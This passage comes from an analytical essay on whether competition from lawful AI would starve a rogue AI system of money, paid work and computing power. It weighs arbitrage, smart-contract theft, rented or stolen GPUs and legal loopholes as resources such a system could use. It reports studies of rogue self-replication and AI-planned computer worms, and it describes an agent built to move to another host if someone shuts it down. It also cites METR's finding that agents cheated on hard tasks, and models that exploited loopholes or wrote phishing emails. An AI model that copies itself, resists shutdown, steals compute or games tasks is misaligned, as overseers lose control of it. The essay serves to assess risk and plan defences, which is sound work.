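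Many gaps also stay open for a long time. In April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues examined the duration of 624 gaps, and 366 of them lasted at least 50 minutes. The rest typically closed within seconds, and the most common kind among them lasted a median of about 16 seconds.

The conversion rule may explain much of this difference. Suppose the "yes" shares in the same three candidates now cost 40, 35 and 28 cents, or $1.03 in total. "No" shares in the first two cost 60 and 65 cents, or $1.25 for the pair. Polymarket will exchange that pair at once for $1 in cash and a "yes" share in the third candidate, which sells for 28 cents. The trader makes 3 cents and can reuse the money immediately. No such exchange exists when the "yes" shares add up to less than $1, so the trader has to hold them until the election is over. The sample contained 36 gaps of the convertible kind and 2,098 of the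 other kind.

Traders can sensibly leave the second kind alone. If the three "yes" shares cost 98 cents and the election is eight months away, buying them earns about 3% a year, which a trader might get from a savings account. A capable AI would leave them alone too. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of the missing conversion, which would let traders correct these prices as well. As with the batch auctions, a small rule change might achieve more than better searchers would.

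In markets that pay out quickly, the remaining price gaps are tiny. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 75 million price snapshots from 173 basketball games in February and March. It found seven gaps within single markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the shortest interval at which prices could be checked. Even those seven may be errors in the data feed, since Gebele and colleagues later compared "yes" and "no" prices over a full week and found only 20 mismatches, all apparently technical glitches. Cheng, Yang and Zou found more gaps between related markets, 290 in total, and those that opened during play lasted a median of 16 seconds. They returned about 1%, but in three quarters of cases a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average, for a profit of around 15 cents.

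Price gaps that take more understanding to find are a better test of AI agents, and they seem to have persisted. In *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, Hongjian Shi and colleagues (2026) used the markets' descriptions and rules to identify 1.9 million logical links among more than 255,000 contracts, compared with the 13 pairs of a year earlier. In a simulation on Polymarket's past prices, an ideal arbitrageur earned 3.5% a week after fees. Gaps lasted longer where the links were harder to discover or the trades were harder to carry out.

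At 3.5% a week, money would grow about sixfold in a year, but a real trader couldn't sustain that return for long. The simulated arbitrageur has no rivals and takes every displayed offer, and the number of offers is limited. Still, the result suggests that in 2026 AI agents hadn't used up the arbitrage opportunities that language models are good at finding. It also shows how a new tool can uncover more of them, much as AISLE argues for software flaws.

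AI forecasts may also be more accurate than some market prices. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu et al., 2026) reports an 80% return from a month of betting on AI forecasts on the prediction market Kalshi. These bets could lose, so this isn't arbitrage, and one good month is weak evidence. But a market that competing AI systems had already searched thoroughly should rarely offer such returns.

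The firms best at finding arbitrage may not have entered prediction markets yet. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported in June that a few large trading firms were experimenting with these markets, while most stayed away because of legal concerns and patchy trading. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the rules often hold technology back. The firms that close price gaps in shares within milliseconds already have the necessary skill, but they mostly weren't using it in prediction markets.

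An AI can also mistake a price gap for an arbitrage opportunity. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found average price differences of 2% to 4% between equivalent bets on different platforms. But some bets only look equivalent. For example, Kalshi and Polymarket both offered bets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used the Central Park weather station and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. A bot that bought "yes" on one platform and "no" on the other could lose both bets.

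### Using a software flaw doesn't fix it

Trading firms acting in their own interest cut the life of a price gap from 97 milliseconds to 7, without anyone organising them or a regulator persuading them to take part. This is an encouraging sign that self-interest can close exploitable opportunities, but software lacks the mechanism that made it work in finance.

Each share that an arbitrageur buys narrows the price gap. But when a thief breaks into a hospital through a flaw in its booking program, the flaw is still there for other thieves to use. Competition between attackers therefore doesn't close flaws the way competition between traders closes price gaps. The exception is an attacker who shuts others out after breaking in. In January 2020, the security company FireEye described one who broke into Citrix network devices, removed other intruders' programs and blocked further use of the flaw,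 but kept a private way in.

The pay is different too. The trader in the first example keeps the whole $125, but someone who reports the hospital's flaw gets whatever the maker chooses to pay, which may be nothing, as with curl since January 2026. Suppose a search costs $100, the reward is $2,000, and a criminal could make $50,000 from the same flaw. By the same reasoning as before, an honest searcher stops when the chance of success falls below 5%, but the criminal continues until it falls below 0.2%. If AI cuts the cost of a search to $1, these limits become 0.05% and 0.002%. Both then search far more thoroughly, but the criminal still continues until flaws are 25 times as rare as when the honest searcher stops.

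This matters less for a company that searches its own products. Google bears part of the damage when criminals attack Chrome, so it has a reason to look for flaws even without a reward. The analogy with finance works fairly well for such companies, but badly for an abandoned router or a program written by volunteers, where the people who could fix a flaw gain almost nothing from fixing it.

One large advantage of software over finance is that fixes last. A patched flaw stays patched even if everyone stops looking for flaws. Arbitrage has to continue because price movements keep opening new gaps. If every arbitrage program stopped running overnight, the gaps between the fund and the futures contract would return within minutes of the market opening.

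## Would a rogue system find less money, paid work and computing power to take?

Price gaps are only a small part of the resources a rogue system could use. Competition from lawful AI can also greatly reduce what such a system could earn from paid work, but there is little sign so far that competition reduces how much it could steal.

### Competing for paid work

Suppose a firm pays a freelancer $20 to copy a stack of invoices into a spreadsheet. An AI system can do the same job with 40 cents' worth of rented computing power. The first AI bookkeeper on the market might charge $15 and keep $14.60. Competitors then underbid it and each other until the price is around 45 cents, since anyone who charges less than 40 cents loses money.

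A rogue system that rents its computing power now makes 5 cents a job instead of $14.60. One that runs on somebody else's computer without permission has no computing bill, so it keeps the whole 45-cent price. That is nine times as much, but only 3% of the $15 it could have charged before the competition arrived.

In the earlier toy calculation, a hundred copies on rented servers stop multiplying once a copy's income falls to its running cost of $10 a day. If those hundred copies run on stolen servers instead, they have $1,000 a day to spend, enough to set up 20 rented copies a day at $50 each. Each rented copy only covers its own rent, so there are 1,500 copies after seventy days. At the original income of $15 a day, there would be about 237,000. Competition that lowers income therefore helps a lot even against a system that steals servers, because it turns exponential growth into steady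 growth, but it stops helping if the system can keep stealing more.

Early evidence on prices points in the expected direction. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in the most affected occupations earned about 5% less per month after ChatGPT appeared. At the time, AI could do far less of their work than it can now.

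The cost of computing, which sets the floor for prices, has fallen much further. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The trend in 2026 is less clear. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, rose about 30% in the first months of the year. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing could support about 1.8 times as much agent work. Together, these two changes would make a typical agent's job about a quarter cheaper, though the figures cover different periods.

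There is less evidence on what AI agents earn when they work for themselves. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. By December, a later version was mostly making a profit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and can move to another host if somebody shuts it down. Competition would hurt such an agent badly because it needs its earnings to keep running.

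Lawful AI systems won't compete for some work, such as writing scam letters, so they won't push down its price, although criminals with open-weight models might. On the other hand, many customers pay extra for a supplier they can sue, and a rogue system would struggle to offer legal recourse.

### Stealing from smart contracts

Theft can bring in money much faster than bookkeeping. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. Because the code and the balance are often public, researchers can attack a private copy of the blockchain to measure how much money a flaw would let someone steal.

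In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models produced working attacks on 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulation. Since some models may have read about the older thefts in training, the researchers separately examined 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together took up to $4.6 million from 19 of these, compared with a best result of about $5,000 a year earlier. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million.

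Xiao and colleagues also had two of the models search 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, apparently the same two, worth a total of $3,694 in simulation. Searching all the contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw.

The developers of these contracts could have run the same search before release. On average, a contract in the sample stood to lose $1.30 ($3,694 divided by 2,849), so a $1.22 search was barely worth paying for in October 2025. It should be better value now. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens (small pieces of text) needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. Cheaper searches also help attackers, but a developer who searches first can fix the flaw before the contract holds any money.

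Fixing vulnerable code may be harder than exploiting it. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best AI agents exploited 43.7% of the test cases but patched only 23.4%. The top agent took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they don't prove that attacking is twice as easy. But many smart contracts can't be changed after release, so a later patch wouldn't protect them.

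### Have real losses fallen?

The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid verified more thefts in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, with losses of over $1 billion. But according to Unchained, about 74% of the stolen money came from attacks on passwords, private keys and the systems around smart contracts, rather than from flaws in the contracts themselves.

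Smart contracts themselves may have become safer. The Block also reports an estimate from Immunefi, a company that runs rewards for reporting flaws, that losses in decentralised finance so far in 2026 were 74% below their 2022 peak. If this compares half a year with a full one, the yearly rate has fallen by about half. Immunefi's head, Mitchell Amador, described a similar improvement in Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year*. Neither of the two largest thefts in April, which totalled about $570 million, exploited a flaw in a smart contract.

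Then, at the end of October, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Martin (2026) reports in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that they moved the money across 20 blockchains in about 20 minutes. Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Investigators blamed North Korea, and Matthews (2026) reports in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that the FBI held the suspected group responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

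Crypto hack losses for 2026 had reached $8.74 billion by early November, compared with $2.51 billion for 2025, according to *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026). Without the largest theft in each year, losses still rose from about $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion. Thieves took another $268 million in November, and Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, attributes more than three quarters of that to wallet breaches.

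These thefts are evidence that the amount of money available to steal has not shrunk. Where contracts became harder to exploit, thieves could target the people and laptops with access to the funds. The thefts don't show what an AI system could steal by itself, though, since state-backed hackers seem to have carried out the largest ones.

Binance froze around $3 billion of the stolen money within about a day, which shows that a fast response can recover some of what better security fails to protect. If a rogue system could spend the other $3.3 billion, it could rent about 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The unfrozen money from the largest cryptocurrency theft in history would therefore pay for less than a tenth of one leading lab's computing. The system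 would also need someone to rent all those chips to a customer they didn't know.

### Computers it could rent or steal

In 2024, the evaluation organisation METR studied *rogue replication*, in which an AI system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists the abilities this requires: making money, getting computers, installing copies on them, and adapting when something goes wrong. It estimates that a system would need to handle tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

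The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that models still couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks to rent cloud computers. Newer models can work alone for much longer, and the checks may be weak. In an online discussion of rogue replication, one commenter expected it to be relatively easy to stop a rogue system from paying for computing, even if its crimes were hard to stop. Another pointed out that dozens of sellers offer GPUs with hardly any identity checks.

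A system that steals its computers can avoid the checks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, or self-copying program, that uses an open-weight model to plan its attacks. In 15 week-long trials on a sealed network of 33 simulated machines, it took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The worm is designed to run its model on infected machines that have a large enough GPU, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Underbidding the worm for bookkeeping work would make no difference, because it doesn't need an income.

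The trial conditions favored the worm in some ways. The researchers had planted a weakness on every machine, and every machine could reach every other. They were also short of hardware, so in the main trials the model ran on their own GPUs instead of stolen ones. In a separate test, they gave the worm full control of machines meant for GPU work, and it got its model running there in 69% of attempts. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert company time to disconnect it.

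A worm like this could run on ordinary computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports self-replication with models small enough to run on consumer GPUs. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, can run models that match the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be longer in real use.

However, it takes many home computers to provide much computing power. By the figures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s. A million such GPUs would equal 330,000 H100s, or about 2% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. A frontier model may also be too large to run on a single gaming GPU, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for many home computers to work well as one. Gaming computers are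 therefore more useful to a small rogue system than to an escaped frontier model.

Data centres outside the leading labs hold much more. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs were shipped in four years, although the revenue and prices they quote imply 12 to 19 million. Most of these GPUs could run the model their worm uses, but nobody knows how many an intruder could reach. If 1% of the computing power in operation were badly guarded, that would come to 160,000 H100s, about as much as the unfrozen Binance money could rent.

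### Does rising demand leave less of it idle?

Higher demand for computing makes it harder for a rogue system to rent. In the toy calculation, a copy earns $15 a day and costs $10 a day to run. If the running cost rises by 30% to $13 and income stays the same, the number of copies grows by 4% a day instead of 10%. After seventy days there are about 1,600 copies instead of 79,000.

Higher prices make each stolen GPU more valuable to a thief. Stealing one unnoticed is probably harder when its owner is using it all day, because the theft slows the owner's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that demand for AI chips was still outstripping supply in November 2026, so a smaller share of them is probably idle. But the total is growing very fast. If 20% of the world's AI computing power were idle this year and 10% next year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, the idle amount would still rise by 30%.

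Much of the new computing power will go to a few large companies. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's AI computing power to about 80% within five years. This probably puts more computing power behind good security, making it harder for outsiders to steal. But a misaligned model run by one of these companies would already be inside that security. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a May 2026 assessment of whether AI systems could start unauthorised copies of themselves on their developers' own machines. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a system that will do anything to finish a task has a reason to take more computing power.

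### Taking vulnerable machines first

Something like Christiano's worst case, in which aligned AI takes vulnerable machines first, happened on a tiny scale during the smart-contract study. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract, and while they were arranging a rescue, an anonymous stranger took the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and four days after the AI found its flaw, a thief used the flaw to take about $1,000.

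In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Another worm, Welchia, entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded the patch and restarted the machine. It patched many computers, but its search for new ones flooded networks with traffic. It used up most of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and the State Department had to shut down its network for nine hours to remove the worm. Because the computers' owners hadn't consented, releasing Welchia was a crime in the United States and many other countries, whatever its author intended.

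A modern AI could search more quietly, but breaking in can still damage the target. Some attacks by Guan's worm failed because the target program had stopped responding properly, probably after an earlier attempt. The same failure on a hospital's server could cause an outage.

The Hajime botnet was less disruptive than Welchia. In 2016, the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to knock websites offline. Hajime appeared soon afterwards, got into the same kinds of devices and blocked several of the connections that Mirai used. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems." The security company Kaspersky estimated in April 2017 that Hajime controlled almost 300,000 devices. Researchers never saw it attack anyone, but internet providers use one of the connections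 it blocked to manage routers, so it could interfere with legitimate repairs. It was also no more lawful than Welchia, and device owners had only its anonymous author's word that it would stay harmless.

Hajime also disappeared whenever a device restarted, because it ran only in temporary memory. It left the factory password unchanged, so whichever program reached the device first could then take it over. Suppose aligned systems have a 90% chance of reaching a vulnerable device first after each restart. Over ten restarts, a rogue system would have a 65% chance of getting there first at least once ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). Taking over a device without fixing the vulnerability therefore protects it poorly, even if aligned systems usually get there first.

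Governments have done similar work with a court's permission. In December 2023, the FBI used a warrant to delete malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers had been using. Many were old models that no longer received updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the hackers' network, but restarting a router removed the block and left it open to reinfection. The Justice Department said its tests had found no effect on the routers' normal functions. In January 2024, the FBI cleaned up routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, and temporarily changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out.

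These operations are legal in the United States partly because of a 2016 change to the federal rules on search warrants. The change lets one judge approve remote searches of computers across the country in a botnet case, but the rule covers only computers that someone has already damaged without permission. Handling Christiano's worst case would require permission to enter machines that are merely vulnerable, and an American warrant wouldn't make it legal to enter such machines abroad.

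Japan has partly allowed this. In 2019, under a special law, a government research institute began trying common passwords on internet-connected devices across the country, with about 200 million addresses to check. When a password worked, the institute asked the internet provider to warn the owner. This avoids breaking devices or leaving a government program in control of them, but each device stays vulnerable until its owner changes the password.

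## Can AI close the gaps in slow or loosely run institutions?

AI is getting better at finding weaknesses in slow or loosely run institutions, but fixing them still depends mostly on legislators, judges and office staff. A fix often takes a new law, just as Japan had to pass one before its researchers could try passwords on other people's cameras.

### Four ways to exploit an institution

*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes a loophole called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich". A *loophole* is a legal use of rules that the people who wrote them never intended. In this one, an American technology company assigned its intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, then moved profits through Irish and Dutch companies to places with little or no tax. The company followed each country's rules, and the tax savings came from how those rules fitted together.

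Weak identity checks are a different problem. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names.

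Volkswagen exploited poor auditing by programming cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted nitrogen oxides. They kept passing the test until scientists at West Virginia University measured emissions while the cars were being driven on the road.

Companies can profit from slow decisions. When an American drug company sued the maker of a generic drug for patent infringement, the suit automatically delayed approval of the generic by up to 30 months. Before 2003, the company could list another patent while the first case was running, sue again and get another delay. Even if it lost in court, it kept its monopoly during the delays.

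Some of these gaps would be much more useful to a rogue system than others. A system living on stolen money would pay no tax, so it would have no use for a tax loophole. But it would need accounts under plausible names, and enough time to use them before anyone closed them, so weak identity checks and slow responses would help it a great deal.

### Searching the law for loopholes

Schneier compared the tax code to a program that takes a year's financial information and calculates the tax owed. Like software, the tax code contains mistakes, and tax lawyers and accountants already make a living by finding the exploitable ones. He argued that AI would also find them, perhaps thousands of them, and that no government could deal with even a few hundred new loopholes at once.

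Defenders could run the same search first. A legislator, a watchdog or a newspaper could give an AI the text of a bill and, before the vote, publish the loopholes it found. Schneier admits that publishing the loopholes wouldn't guarantee a fix, but it would at least make them part of the debate.

He expected the law's ambiguity to slow AI down, because somebody would have to translate the law into a form that computers could handle. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that relies on this kind of translation. Simulated taxpayers try out transactions under formalised rules, and unusually profitable sequences may point to avoidance schemes. Translating the law takes a lot of work, but language models can now skip that step and read the statutes directly.

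Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed using AI in this way in 2022, in a project called Shelter Check. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), they described its aim as finding tax strategies "before tax accountants and lawyers do". They tested how close models were to doing this in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They collected 36 known American strategies, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive schemes. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct.

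In one test, researchers deleted a step from a tax strategy and asked models to supply it. At best, a model supplied the right step slightly over half the time. They also gave two older models only the taxpayer's situation, the goals and the relevant law, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work, 11 from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

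One of o1-preview's strategies seems to be new. Suppose a fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains $100 when the other loses $100. A taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it closes the losing bet, and can claim a $90 loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share is 10%, and the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer owes tax on a $10 gain, which leaves a net deduction of $80 even though the two bets together neither made nor lost money.

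The expert gave this strategy the top grade, but *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) concludes that it would probably lose in court. The grade covered only the law supplied to the model, so a success rate of one in four may be too high.

Tax strategies are much harder to check than software attacks. Mozilla's AI could run each suspected attack on Firefox and drop the ones that failed, but nobody can test a tax strategy that way, because the outcome depends on a judge. Tax lawyers have to check the strategies, and many charge over $1,000 an hour. Models were poor substitutes. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered a step so that a strategy couldn't work, the three leading models still called it at least arguable in 12 to 20 of the 36 cases. Taxpayers can also act on less certainty than the government can, since an arguable strategy may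 escape penalties and most people who use one hope they won't be audited.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers ordinary tax work and not loophole-finding, the best 2026 models score between 71% and 88%, depending on the type of task.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a wider range of rules. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a small open-weight model to get the best outcome it could under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Another model simulated the consequences. The trained model's strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real fixes had closed.

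The training mattered less than this suggests, because the same model found 54% when the researchers sampled many answers from it without training. The model may also have already read about some of these loopholes. But on loopholes planted in fictional worlds, where memory would help much less, the model found 61% with sampling alone and 52% with training. So the study is stronger evidence that models can find loopholes than it is that training teaches them to find loopholes.

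Each time the model exploited a loophole, an automatic process added a rule against it. Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing, often because the new rule addressed the wording of a trick but not the trick itself. The highest scores mostly came early, though, so the later loopholes seem to have been worth less. In the drug-patent simulation, the first rule matched the one Congress passed in 2003, and some later ones resembled bills that Congress still hadn't passed in 2026.

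*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) reports a much weaker result. Lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation, and the best of six models found 10% of them, with a margin of error that extends to zero. The test accepted only one answer per puzzle, while Liu's model had many attempts at rules with several loopholes. Sadler and Sherburn also focus more on flaws a misaligned AI might want, such as one that invalidates an AI safety law or ties up the regulator during an emergency.

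### How long does it take to patch a law?

Some legal fixes are as fast as software patches. In December 2017, a new American tax law capped the deduction for property taxes, and people planned to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 property taxes early. Five days after the president signed the law, the IRS ruled that this mostly wouldn't work. It could act quickly because it only had to interpret the law.

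Changing the text takes longer, even when nobody defends it. The same law accidentally left some bereaved military families with tax bills of $10,000 or more. Congress repealed the provision in December 2019, two years after passing it, although Schneier's essay describes the mistake as still unfixed in 2021.

Gaps in a constitution can be even harder to close. Australia's has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members discovered that they were citizens of other countries under those countries' laws. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government's majority was in danger. Sadler and Sherburn estimate that the disruption lasted about 18 months.

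The slowest repairs are those that cost somebody money. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, gives the example of carried interest, a rule that lets investment fund managers pay the lower capital-gains rate on part of their earnings. Several American administrations have tried to end it, but lobbyists have protected it for decades. Ireland decided in 2014 to end the Double Irish tax loophole, but let companies already using it continue until the end of 2020.

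Bureaucracies are slow, as Yudkowsky points out, but a legal loophole can also stay open because a fund manager who profits from it can lobby Congress to keep it. A criminal who exploits a flaw in Firefox has no such influence over Mozilla. Finding more loopholes doesn't change that. Searching bills for loopholes before the vote looks more promising, because nobody's income depends on them yet. It would help less with loopholes that lobbyists insert on purpose. Schneier, in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, expects AI to write "micro-legislation", small provisions that quietly benefit one person or group.

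The evidence for pre-testing is limited. Liu et al. and Blair-Stanek et al. showed that models can find loopholes, but they didn't test whether legislators would close the loopholes once shown them.

### What auditors have found

Fraud control offers better evidence, because auditors have measured the results. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began taking online requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the service received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in its first year and a half.

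In May 2022, the department began using a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances, which staff then reviewed. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the model was about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but it saved only an estimated £4.4 million. It also sent too many older claimants and foreign nationals for review. Meanwhile, thousands of people checked 1.15 million existing Universal Credit claims by hand and saved £581 million. The model handled only advances, so the two figures don't show that people are better at this than AI. But the model's savings were about 0.1% of the £4.5 billion the department saved by tackling fraud from April 2022 to March 2025.

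The overpayment rate has fallen slowly. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts it at 6.0% of benefit spending, excluding the state pension, compared with 6.2% a year earlier and 4.7% before the pandemic. Because spending grew, the amount overpaid still rose from £9.3 billion to £9.7 billion. AI probably contributed little to the lower rate. A minister states in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

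Some of the remaining gaps can be closed without clever AI. The department overpaid £62 million because it didn't account for claimants' income from other benefits, and the auditors point out that this information was often in its own records.

Closing a gap carelessly can also hurt honest people. Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for families whose travel records suggested they had emigrated. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit after staff dropped a check against payroll records. The scheme used data matching, not modern AI, but a more capable system working from the same bad data could make the same mistake faster. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors approved of the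 search for new methods and blamed staffing problems for one of the errors.

American auditors describe similar limits. Federal agencies' estimated improper payments, which include errors as well as fraud, rose to $186bn in 2025 (Global Government Forum, *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*). In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist at Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told lawmakers that AI would help only with good data and skilled staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* warns that skills gaps at the tax authority could substantially limit its further use of AI.

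### More paperwork than people can read

AI also increases the work these institutions have to do, as it did for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined civil complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. AI detectors are very unreliable. One flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their estimate against filings that were almost certainly AI-written because they cited nonexistent court cases.

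A legal complaint drafted with AI isn't necessarily a bad one. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes people who might otherwise have struggled to bring a case. But Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida judges criticised a lawyer for AI-generated "frivolous, scattershot arguments", and Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports a similar warning from an appeal judge in British Columbia. These individual cases don't measure how much slower the courts have become.

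Institutions can build up backlogs, as software developers do with unfixed flaws. If a court can process 100 filings a week and AI raises the number it receives from 90 to 120, the court will be more than ten weeks behind after a year.

Institutions can limit how much each person submits. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that a Florida appeal court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing without a lawyer to represent him after he "flooded" a lower court with documents, many of them AI-generated. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications at six per researcher a year, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. These limits work because the court and the agency know who is submitting, so against a rogue system with ten thousand invented names, they would work only as well as the identity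 checks.

### Can people learn to resist AI-written scams?

An AI system that can't get past an institution's checks may be able to persuade an employee to let it in. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 volunteers *phishing* emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link. Of those sent a generic message, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent a personal message by an AI that had researched them. Emails written by human experts also got 54%. The study was small, and its models are now two years old, so newer ones may well do better.

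Training people to spot phishing emails seems to help very little. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated ones to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. AI didn't tailor the emails to individuals, so this is only indirect evidence about AI-written scams, but the same training is unlikely to work better against more convincing messages.

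Filters look more promising for single emails. In Heiding's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of the phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. If a rogue system sends 1,000 personalised phishing emails and 54% of the people who see them click, such a filter cuts the number of victims from 540 to about 16, though one victim may be enough to get into a company.

Long conversations are harder to filter because each message can look harmless. Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) had people chat for a week with either a human or an AI agent, as in a romance scam. Of those who chatted with the AI, 46% did what it asked at the end, compared with 18% for the human. Standard safety filters flagged none of the conversations. The trial was small, and the final request was harmless.

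The most reliable protection may be to limit what an attacker gains by deceiving someone. Google began requiring staff to log in with physical security keys in early 2017. A key responds only to the real website, so an employee who believes a fake one still can't give the attacker a working login. The company said in 2018 that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since the requirement began.

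Security keys can't stop someone from sending money willingly. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of senior colleagues. If the bank had required a second employee to phone the finance director on a known number before approving the transfer, the scammers would also have had to fool that employee and intercept the call.

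## Does deploying AI create new opportunities to exploit?

A company that uses AI agents to look for flaws usually also has agents writing software, and gives them passwords and budgets for that work. The new software has its own flaws, and the passwords are worth stealing. Deployment therefore helps Christiano's plan only if it closes exploitable opportunities faster than it creates them.

### How often is AI-written code insecure?

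In *BaxBench* (2025), Mark Vero and colleagues had language models write small web applications and then attacked the results. The best model produced a working program 62% of the time, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. In *Broken by Default* (2026), seven models of about the same age each gave vulnerable answers to between 48% and 62% of 500 prompts.

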